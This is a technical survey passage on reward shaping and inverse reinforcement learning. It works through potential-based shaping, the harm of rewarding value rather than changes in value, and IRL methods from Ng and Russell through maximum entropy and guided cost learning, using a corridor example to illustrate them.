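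But computing $V$ requires solving the task, so a designer has to use an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested ways of making one. Their first environment was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a reward of −1 per step. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal therefore gains roughly 0.8 squares per step from most squares, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. They also tried half that amount. In a second grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on the number already collected. Klassen concludes that potentials can help people find useful shaping rewards in practice.

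These estimates were easy to make because distance is a good indicator of value on an open grid. In a maze, the square nearest the goal may be at a dead end. Demonstrations are another source of estimates, and some methods learn a potential from them.

### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping does nothing for Q-learning that a different set of starting estimates would not do. He compared two learners. One starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the task's own reward. Suppose both have the same experiences, and so far their estimates have changed by the same amounts $\Delta(s,a)$. After the next step, the first learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

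$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s',a') + \Delta(s',a')\big) - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta(s,a).$$

The second learner's error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q_0(s',a') + \Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\big) - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a).$$

$\Phi(s')$ does not depend on $a'$, so it can come out of the maximum, and the two expressions are equal. By induction, both learners make the same correction at every step. Their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so they also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, such as greedy or $\varepsilon$-greedy selection.

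Wiewiora concludes that with a table of states, one should initialise the value estimates and leave the reward alone, as Sutton and Barto advised for knowledge of how to play. He thinks shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous or the agent's own representation of the state is limited, since the potential can be any function of the state.

The equivalence also explains when a potential speeds up learning and when it does harm. Wiewiora points out that the search for a goal can take exponential time if the estimates start below the true values, but that in a deterministic environment it stays polynomial if they start above them. For example, a potential of 1 in every corridor cell and 0 outside contains no information about which way to go. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is equivalent to a penalty of 0.05 for every press before the last, or to starting every estimate at 1. The agent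 then seeks out untried buttons, as it does with the reward of −1 per press, so it finds the exit in polynomial time.

If the potential instead falls by 0.1 per cell, the optimal policy is still unchanged, as the theorem guarantees. But the agent learns from its first attempts that moving forward loses reward and falling back recovers it, so it stays near cell 1. If it explores by pressing a random button 10 per cent of the time, it presses the correct button in any cell with probability 0.05, and its chance of getting out in 20 presses is about 1 in $10^{26}$, compared with 1 in a million when it pressed at random throughout. An agent that never reaches the exit doesn't benefit from the unchanged optimal policy, so Parr's claim that this limits the damage from a terrible potential holds only for where learning would eventually end up.

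### When shaping shortens the search

Even the best general-purpose exploration method may have to visit every state at least once, and most environments have too many states for this to be practical. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is why practitioners prefer shaping to dedicated exploration methods, and analyse when shaping lets an agent skip part of the environment.

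They assume that the designer can supply a rough value function $\tilde V$ that is not too low anywhere, meaning that for some factor $\beta \geq 1$,

$$V(s) \leq \beta\,\tilde V(s) \quad \text{in every state.}$$

Their algorithm modifies an optimistic explorer by using $\tilde V$ in two ways. It scales the exploration bonus by $\tilde V$, so the agent explores less where there is little to gain, and it caps the estimated value of each state at $\beta\,\tilde V(s)$. Once the cap on a region falls below what the agent can get elsewhere, the agent has no reason to go there. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on the right. An uninformed explorer searches both halves, while an agent with a good $\tilde V$ can rule out the left half.

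Gupta and colleagues prove a regret bound with two parts. One part depends on the quality of $\tilde V$ and grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other is the ordinary regret of the unshaped algorithm, which grows with the square root of that number but counts only the states that $\tilde V$ could not rule out. So shaping reduces regret a lot when much of the environment is irrelevant and $\tilde V$ is accurate enough to rule it out. If $\beta$ has to be large, the caps are loose and exclude very little. In the corridor, every cell is on the way out, so no part is irrelevant and a value estimate can only help the agent tell the buttons apart.

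This analysis doesn't apply directly to every shaped reward. The algorithm uses the same kind of knowledge in a way that keeps its estimates optimistic, rather than adding $F$ to the reward. The proof covers episodic tasks with a finite number of states.

### What engineers do

Accounts differ on how widely people use potential-based shaping. Parr tells his students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping". Gupta and colleagues write that potential-based shaping is rarely used in practice, and that most applications rely on carefully handcrafted rewards that may change the optimal policy.

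Two recent projects on bicycles suggest how both could be partly right. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a reward with many hand-weighted terms. The largest weight, 200, is on a term that depends on the change in distance to a goal point since the last step. This term is a difference of potentials without the discount. It closes the loophole that Randløv and Alstrøm's agent found, because riding away cancels the reward for riding closer. But the other terms include plain penalties, such as those for leaning sideways or exceeding 2.5 metres per second, and rewards for keeping certain joints near zero. *CycleRL* (2026) trains its controller on a weighted sum of five terms, one of which is a constant reward for every time step the bicycle stays up.

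A constant reward for staying up would be dangerous in a task with a destination, because the agent could collect more reward by not arriving. But in *CycleRL* the controller has to keep its balance while following a commanded speed and heading, so staying up is part of the task and there is no destination to avoid. Many of the penalties in the acrobatics project also express real preferences about how the bicycle should move, so these engineers don't want to preserve the optimal policy of some simpler reward. The theorem matters most when the designer has fully specified the task and adds rewards only to speed up learning, as in the corridor.

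### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a three-state example in which a slightly wrong shaping reward does more than slight harm, even though it rewards states that really are on the way to the goal.

The agent spends most of its time in the first state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and enters a second state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to a third state, which has a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the first. The agent should maximise its average reward per step, so it should always move on. The second state is useful only because it leads to the third.

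With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer rewards the second state with $M/20 = 5$ instead of −1, to encourage the agent to pass through it. A cycle then earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the second state forever earns 5 per step, so the agent stays. Under the true reward, it gets −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

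Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for the same three states. They consider rewards that mix the true reward with the optimal value function:

$$(1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V(s), \qquad 0 < \beta \leq 1.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture and is unrelated to the factor used by Gupta and colleagues. However small $\beta$ is, the best policy for the mixture earns −1 per step in some environments with a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$.

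$V$ is the ideal potential, but the mixture uses it differently from potential-based shaping. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for a change in value, so an agent that stays in the second state gains nothing from the shaping after it arrives. The mixture rewards the agent at every step for the value of its current state. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of how humanoid robots learn to walk, calls this direct reward shaping. The same value function can therefore produce the best possible shaping reward or the worst possible policy, depending on whether the designer rewards changes in value or the value itself.

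The three-state environment is so sensitive because the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state but can return any number of times to a state with high value and low reward. Many goal-reaching tasks also limit returns to the high-reward state, because reaching the goal ends the episode. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in a broad range of complex environments, but their theorem covers only this one, and they say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict to hold in real settings. They also show that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can lead to the same confusion of value with reward, so using an algorithm to produce the reward is not enough to avoid the problem.

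## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A designer who shapes a reward by hand has to guess which states count as progress and how much each is worth. Classical IRL methods instead infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the main difficulty is choosing among them.

### When a reward makes the expert optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, where the transition probabilities and the expert's complete policy (an action for every state) are given. The output is a reward $R(s)$ for every state.

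Let $P_E$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, so that row $s$ lists the chances of each next state when the expert acts in $s$. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_E V$, which gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R.$$

The reward $R(s)$ is the same whatever the expert does in $s$. Her action is therefore optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to. In symbols, $P_E V \geq P_a V$ for every $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

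$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The condition is both necessary and sufficient. $R$ is the only unknown, so each row is a linear inequality in the rewards.

In the corridor, the condition consists of 20 inequalities, $V(n+1) \geq V(1)$ for $n = 1, \dots, 20$, where $V(21)$ is the value of being outside. A reward of 1 for being outside satisfies them all, and so does the degenerate reward of zero everywhere.

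Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the condition geometrically. Each inequality allows half of the space of possible rewards, and the rewards that pass lie where all these halves overlap. They distinguish problems where infinitely many nonzero rewards pass, and the expert can be strictly better than the alternatives, from problems where she can at best tie with them. They also describe a case in which no nonzero reward passes. However, a constant reward always passes, because every policy then earns the same, so this case should be the one where only constant rewards pass.

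A reward that depends only on the state cannot explain some behavior. Suppose a person keeps walking back and forth between two rooms, although she could stay in either. If one room had a higher reward, she would stay there, so the two rewards must be equal. But then staying would be as good as walking, so no reward on rooms explains why she walks. A reward on actions can explain it, for example a reward of 1 each time she walks through the door.

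### Choosing a reward by margin

To pick one reward from the many that pass, Ng and Russell maximise the expert's advantage over the next best action, added up over all states, and subtract a penalty for large rewards:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_s \min_{a \neq a_E} \big[(P_E - P_a) V\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action in $s$. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no $|R(s)|$ may exceed a fixed limit, since otherwise doubling every reward would double the advantage. The problem is a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the designer's choice. As The Gradient explains, raising it produces a simpler reward that is nonzero in only a few states.

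The corridor is regular enough to solve by hand. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a limit of 1 on each reward, the first sum in the objective is $\sum_{n=1}^{20} \big(V(n+1) - V(1)\big)$. Raising the reward of cell $m$ by 1 makes that cell and the cells before it more valuable, which helps, but it also raises $V(1)$, which the sum subtracts 20 times. The net effect is

$$20\,\big(1 - 2 \times 0.95^{\,m-1}\big).$$

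This is −20 for cell 1, turns positive at cell 15 and reaches about 5.7 outside. With $\lambda = 0$, the programme therefore gives cells 1 to 14 a reward of −1, and cells 15 to 20 and the outside a reward of +1. As $\lambda$ rises, the rewards with the smallest effects drop to zero first. The reward for being outside disappears when $\lambda$ passes 5.7. When $\lambda$ is between 18 and 20, the only nonzero reward is −1 for cell 1, and above 20 the programme returns the useless all-zero reward.

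The penalty on cell 1 makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, even without a reward for reaching the exit, because an agent in the corridor can avoid cell 1 only by moving forward. It is also a good training signal, since every wrong press immediately puts the agent in cell 1. So a reward that is nonzero in a single state can still act as a dense reward for a learning agent, provided the agent's mistakes lead to that state.

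Whether an agent can learn quickly from an inferred reward is partly luck. Ng and Russell's criteria were meant to separate the expert's policy from worse ones, and they don't account for learning speed. One of the reward functions in their experiments, which The Gradient reproduces, has a single rewarded state and zeros elsewhere. A penalty that favours such simple rewards can therefore favour ones that an exploring agent has trouble finding.

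Later researchers varied the criterion. Komanduru and Honorio look for the smallest reward that makes every advantage at least 1, which excludes the all-zero answer. They also consider transition probabilities estimated from data. The number of samples sufficient for a correct answer grows roughly as $n^2 \log(nk)/\beta^2$ for $n$ states and $k$ actions, where $\beta$ is the advantage that some reward of total size 1 gives the expert in every state. If no reward gives the expert a positive advantage in every state, $\beta$ is zero and no finite amount of data guarantees a correct reward. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) instead maximises the gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This helps avoid the all-zero reward, but not a sparse one. In a 20-cell corridor, a random agent almost never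 gets out in 20 presses, so a reward of 1 for leaving already gives nearly the largest gap that a reward on leaving can.

### From a table of states to features

A complete policy is rarely available, and a table of rewards becomes useless when there are too many states to list. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It describes each state by $k$ features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

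$$R(s) = w_1 \phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k \phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

The algorithm starts with a random policy and searches for reward weights under which the expert outperforms it. It then trains a new policy on the reward they define, adds that policy to the set the expert must outperform, and repeats. Nearly all later IRL methods likewise have an inner loop that trains a policy on the current reward and an outer loop that revises the reward by comparing that policy with the expert.

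*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned the scheme into a method with a guarantee. Its inputs are an MDP without a reward, the features (each between 0 and 1), some expert trajectories and a reinforcement learning algorithm for the inner loop. With a linear reward, the expected return of any policy is

$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \text{where} \quad \mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

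The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the feature expectations of policy $\pi$, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects in an average episode. Averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the expert's vector, $\mu_E$. The policy's expected return under any reward that is linear in the features is the dot product of the reward's weights and $\mu(\pi)$.

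This leads to a very short proof that the learner can do well without knowing the true reward. Suppose that the true weights are $w^*$, with absolute values adding up to at most 1, and that the learner has found a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then

$$\big|\,w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E\,\big| \;\leq\; \|w^*\|_2 \,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\leq\; 1 \times \varepsilon.$$

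The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. So the learner's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under every reward in the class, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng stress that the weights their algorithm finds along the way may be quite different from $w^*$.

### Closing the distance to the expert

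The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, keeps a point $\bar\mu$ that starts at the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy. It then repeats four steps:

1. Set the reward weights to $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$.
2. Stop if the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Train an optimal policy on the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$.

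The reward is positive for features the expert collects more of than the learner, and negative for those she collects less of. The new policy is optimal for this reward, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in the direction of $w$ as the expert's, and the line from the old point to them passes closer to $\mu_E$ than the old point is. The number of rounds is at most of the order of $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$, times a logarithm. The other algorithm, the max-margin method, chooses the weights that separate the expert from all earlier policies by the widest margin, as a support vector machine separates two classes of points.

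Both produce a list of policies. The designer can inspect the list and choose one, or let the agent draw one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that make the average feature expectations match the expert's. The averages can match even if the agent never behaves like the expert in any single episode. If the only feature is the car's distance from the left kerb, an agent that drives in the left lane in half its episodes and the right lane in the others matches an expert who always drives in the middle.

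Progress in step 4 depends on the inner loop finding the optimal policy in step 3. If the only feature in the 20-cell corridor is whether the agent has left, step 1 produces a positive reward only for leaving, because the expert always leaves and an untrained agent almost never does. This is the sparse reward the designer started with, so an inner loop that explores at random gets stuck as before.

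### Two early experiments

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. Each region had a 10 per cent chance of having a positive reward, and 30 per cent of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. With one feature per region, the algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few expert trajectories, while three methods that copied actions directly needed far more. One of these repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random, so it needed examples from much of the grid.

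Their theoretical bound requires far more data than the experiment did. With 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$, it requires about 100,000 trajectories to come within 10 per cent of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiment suggests that ordinary cases can be much easier.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment is poor evidence that IRL helps agents find sparse rewards, although they describe the grid's rewards as sparse. The inner loop solved the grid exactly by dynamic programming with known transition probabilities, so it did not need to explore. Episodes also started from squares all over the grid. Abbeel and Ng measured how many demonstrations an expert must give, not how long an agent must search.

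In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could move to any lane or drive off the road on either side. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers chose a policy from the resulting list by inspection. The table gives the share of time spent in collision and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

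| Driving style | Demonstration | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

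The signs of the weights make sense, even though the theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The weight on collisions is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars, even though he hit about as many as the driver who aimed for them from the roadside. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to score the policies against, so they could report only that each policy qualitatively reproduced its driving style. Other features matched less closely. For example, the nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the policy trained on his driving spent 32 per cent there.

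### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed maximum-margin planning in 2006 for problems such as routing a vehicle across a map. The inputs are maps with an expert's path drawn on each, and the output is a single set of weights that turns the features of any map into travel costs. In the language of rewards, the method looks for small weights $w$ such that

$$w \cdot f(\tau_E) \;\geq\; w \cdot f(\tau) + L(\tau) \quad \text{for every other path } \tau,$$

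where $f$ adds up the features along a path and $L$ measures how far $\tau$ departs from the expert's path $\tau_E$. A near-copy of the expert's route may score almost as well as the original, while a very different route has to score much worse. There are too many paths to check one by one, so the algorithm asks an ordinary planner for the path that comes closest to breaking the rule, then shifts the weights towards the expert's features and away from that path's. Since no weights may satisfy every inequality when the expert is inconsistent, the method allows violations at a price. Fox (2015), in *Inverse Optimal Control*, shows the approach as a pipeline from sensor data to a cost map to a planner, in which different example paths lead to different cost maps. The planner works on a map it already has, so it finds even a distant destination without trial and error.

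### Maximum entropy

Margin-based methods assume that the expert is clearly better than the alternatives. But real drivers take detours and change their minds, and two drivers may choose different routes between the same places. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) replaced the single best path with a probability for every path, so imperfect choices are less likely but still possible.

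Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature counts of a trajectory $\tau$, the undiscounted total of each feature along it, and let $f_E$ be the expert's average feature counts. Many probability distributions over trajectories have average feature counts equal to $f_E$. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, which is the most evenly spread distribution that matches the expert's average counts. This choice adds no preferences beyond those needed to explain the counts, which removes the arbitrariness of mixing policies.

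In a deterministic environment, the form of the distribution follows from a short calculation. Introduce a multiplier $\theta_i$ for each feature that has to match and a multiplier $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ is zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \eta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},$$

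where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}$ over all trajectories. The product $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory under a reward with weights $\theta$, so the multipliers are the inferred reward. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each additional unit of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable.

The remaining task is to find $\theta$. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $\theta \cdot f_E - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

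$$f_E - \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_\tau e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)} f(\tau) \;=\; f_E - E_\theta[f].$$

The last term is the average feature counts of a learner that follows the current distribution. Each update therefore raises the reward for whatever the expert does more than the learner and lowers it for whatever the expert does less. The projection method uses the same difference in feature counts as its reward, but here the difference accumulates over rounds. The log-probability is concave in $\theta$, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck in an inferior local maximum.

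Adding up every trajectory would take far too long in most environments, but dynamic programming gives the same answer. Let $\tilde V_t(s)$ be the logarithm of the summed weights of all trajectories that start in $s$ with $t$ steps left. Then $\tilde V_0 = 0$ and

$$\tilde V_t(s) = \log \sum_a e^{\,r(s,a) + \tilde V_{t-1}(s')}, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{\,r(s,a) + \tilde V_{t-1}(s') - \tilde V_t(s)}.$$

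This is the Bellman equation with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. Following $\pi$ forward from the starting state gives the expected feature counts. Rawat and Rust show that economists had derived the same choice probabilities from a different assumption, that people maximise exactly but respond to random shocks an observer can't see. When transitions are random, the trajectory formula must be adjusted so that the learner doesn't behave as if it could choose their outcomes. Ziebart later did this by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far.

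### One update in a three-cell corridor

A corridor of three cells is small enough to work through by hand. Each episode lasts three presses. There are six features, one for each combination of cell and button. The expert presses the right button three times and leaves the corridor. All the weights $\theta$ start at zero, so every trajectory is equally probable and the learner presses at random.

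The learner makes its first press in cell 1. Before the second press, it is in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability. Before the third, it is in cell 1 with probability 0.5, and in cells 2 and 3 with probability 0.25 each. On average, it therefore makes 2 presses in cell 1, 0.75 in cell 2 and 0.25 in cell 3, split evenly between the two buttons. With a step size of 1, the new reward is the expert's count minus the learner's.

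| Cell and button | Expert's count | Learner's count | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, right | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Cell 2, right | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Cell 3, right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Cell 1, wrong | 0 | 1.000 | −1 |
| Cell 2, wrong | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Cell 3, wrong | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

One demonstration has produced a dense reward that rises towards the goal, because a random learner seldom gets far and so its behaviour differs most from the expert's in the later cells. In every cell, pressing the correct button also earns exactly 1 more than pressing the wrong one, because the expert presses only the correct button and the random learner presses both equally often. Even a myopic agent can learn the corridor from this reward.

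Under the new weights, the expert's trajectory has a return of 1.5, and its probability rises from 12.5 per cent to about 55 per cent. A second update raises it to about 72 per cent. The weights never converge, because an infinitely large reward best explains an expert who makes no mistakes. Practitioners therefore stop early or penalise large weights.

The same calculation applies to 20 cells and 20 presses. The reward for the right button is then −4.25 in cell 1 and above 0.99 from cell 10 onwards, and it is still 1 higher than the reward for the wrong button in every cell. The calculation works even if the learner has never come close to escaping. If the learner has never reached cell 15, its count there is zero, and the reward for the right button in that cell is 1. A demonstration avoids the million-episode search because the expert's record supplies information about cells the learner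 has never reached.

### What the features contribute

The dense reward depends on the features as much as on the demonstration. Suppose the corridor has three cells and the only feature is whether the agent has left it. The expert's count is then 1 and the random learner's is 0.125, so the update gives a reward of 0.875 for leaving and nothing for anything else. This is the original sparse reward with a slightly smaller value.

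With one feature for each cell-and-button pair, the inferred reward is dense but contains little more information than a cloned policy. An intermediate choice of features makes better use of IRL. Suppose the record lists only the cells the expert visited, and there is one feature for each cell and one for being outside. The expert's counts are 1 for all four features. The learner's are 2, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.125, so the new rewards are −1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.875. The agent still has to try the buttons, but it finds out immediately whether it has moved to a better cell. Behavioural cloning can't use this record, because it contains no actions to copy.

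In larger problems, features also need to carry over to states that the expert never visited. A weight on "two-lane road" applies to every such road, while a weight on one street applies only there. Choosing features that are informative at most steps but general enough to transfer takes much the same judgement as shaping a reward by hand, although the designer no longer has to set the amounts. Neural networks can also learn the features, but some of the guarantees are then lost.

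### Reward harvesting and the outer loop

An inferred reward can have the same loopholes as one written by hand. Suppose the designer of the three-cell corridor takes the reward from the first update and trains an agent on it in episodes of 30 presses. Two correct presses followed by a wrong one in cell 3 bring the agent back to cell 1 with a total reward of $0 + 0.625 - 0.125 = 0.5$. Ten such circuits give 5.0, while leaving directly gives 1.5, so the agent goes in circles, as it did with the bonus of 0.1 per step.

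But IRL can correct the circling, which fixed shaping cannot, if its outer loop is still running. The circling agent presses the right button 10 times in each of the first two cells, where the expert pressed it once, and the wrong button 10 times in cell 3, where she never pressed it. An update based on these differences, with a step size of 0.1, changes the rewards for the right buttons to −0.9, −0.275 and 0.975, and lowers the reward for the wrong button in cell 3 to −1.125. The total reward is now −2.3 for a circuit and −0.2 for leaving, so the best policy is to leave at once. The right button still has a higher reward than the wrong one in every cell.

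Harvesting, in which an agent repeats a loop to collect reward, can be detected to the extent that the features record it. The looping agent accumulates more of some feature than the expert did, and the next update lowers the reward for that feature. A designer who stops updating the reward and reuses the latest version in longer episodes or a different environment loses this protection.

### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

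Maximum entropy IRL was first applied to real driving, where people's choices are noisy. For *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same four researchers collected over 100,000 miles of routes from more than 25 taxi drivers. They fitted a cost to features of each road segment, such as its type and number of lanes, and used the model to predict a driver's turn at the next intersection, her route to a known destination, and her destination given the first part of her route. The last prediction uses Bayes' rule to turn the probability of a partial route, given each possible destination, into a probability for each destination. A method that returns only the best route can't do this because it doesn't assign a probability to every route.

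The Google Maps project addresses the same kind of problem on a far larger scale. Its better routes are strong evidence that IRL can recover people's preferences, but much weaker evidence that it helps with sparse rewards. A navigation program can use its map to compute a route to any address, so reaching the destination was not difficult. Both projects needed demonstrations to learn which of many successful routes people prefer.

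### As good as the expert

According to Ziebart and colleagues, maximum entropy IRL has the same performance guarantees as the earlier methods, for the same reason. If the learner's feature counts match the expert's, they earn the same return under any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. This holds even if the designer doesn't know the true reward and the inferred one is wrong. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward.

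The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on something the features leave out. Suppose episodes in the 20-cell corridor last 20 presses, and there is one feature per cell but none for being outside. An agent that walks to cell 20 and presses the wrong button there on its last press has visited every cell exactly once, like the expert. Its feature counts match the expert's exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, but it has never left the corridor. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss stays small when the part of the true reward that the features don't capture is small in every state, but here the features capture none of the reward. Someone who already has a sparse reward can avoid this by including it among the features.

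Matching also limits how well the learner can do, and it guarantees a nearly optimal learner only if the expert is optimal. Suppose the expert presses the wrong button once in cell 10, goes back to cell 1 and needs 30 presses to get out. With one feature for each cell and button and no time limit, a learner that matches her counts presses the wrong button on half its visits to cell 10. It makes one mistake per episode on average and also needs about 30 presses, although 20 would be enough. The method reproduces the expert's error along with her skill because nothing in her record marks the wrong press as a mistake.

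## Learning rewards with neural networks

Classical IRL relies on a short list of informative features and often on known transition probabilities, but a robot with a camera usually has neither. The methods in this section therefore replace hand-picked features with neural networks, and known transition probabilities with recorded or trial runs.

Many different reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, so the rewards a neural network learns are partly guesswork in situations far from those demonstrations. This matters when the environment's own rewards are sparse, because an agent learning by trial and error spends much of its early training in such situations, where it most needs guidance.

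### A game between a reward and a policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, write IRL as a two-player game:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of the reward $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The players are two optimisation procedures. The reward player looks for an $f$ that makes the expert outscore the learner by as much as possible, and the policy player changes $\pi$ to close the gap. As with matching feature expectations, closing the gap for every allowed $f$ makes the learner as good as the expert under the true reward, if that reward is among them.

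In the three-cell corridor with three presses per episode, suppose every reward must lie between −1 and 1 and the learner presses at random. The reward player's best choice is 1 for the correct buttons in cells 2 and 3 and −1 for every wrong button. The reward for the correct button in cell 1 doesn't matter, because the expert and the learner both press it once per episode on average. The gap between their average total rewards per episode is then 3. The policy player can close it by pressing only correct buttons.

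If the reward and the policy were always fully optimised against each other's latest version, both could keep changing indefinitely. Algorithms therefore usually update one more slowly, for example by optimising it against the average of the other's past versions. Maximum entropy IRL updates the reward slowly and fully optimises the policy against each new reward. Swamy and colleagues point out that, whichever one is updated slowly, the algorithm repeatedly solves a full reinforcement learning problem, which in the worst case takes exponentially many interactions in the length of the episode.

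Once the learner matches the expert, the gap is zero for every $f$, so it no longer provides a basis for choosing one reward over another. The resulting policy imitates the expert, but the final reward may be useless for training another agent.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted number of times a policy visits each state-action pair. They prove that with no restrictions on the reward, maximum entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. But in a large environment, a few demonstrations contain almost none of the possible pairs, and a learner that matched them exactly could never visit the others. Practical methods therefore require only an approximate match.

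### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, keep the maximum entropy model but let a neural network compute the cost $c_\theta(\tau)$ of a trajectory, which is its reward with the sign reversed. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$. Since nobody can add this up over all trajectories, they estimate the sum from $M$ sampled ones and minimise

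$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) \;+\; \log \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The first sum covers the $N$ demonstrations. In the second, $q(\tau_j)$ is the probability that the sampler produces $\tau_j$, and dividing by it corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. Minimising the expression lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, especially samples whose current cost is low.

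The estimate is poor if the sampler misses the trajectories that matter. In the 20-cell corridor, random pressing would produce a successful 20-press trajectory only about once in a million attempts. Finn and colleagues therefore use the policy in training as the sampler, and repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to the pool of samples.
2. Update the cost network using the pool and the demonstrations.
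3. Improve the policy by a limited amount on the new cost.

This makes the cost update one step in training the policy, so the algorithm doesn't need a full reinforcement learning run for every change in the cost.

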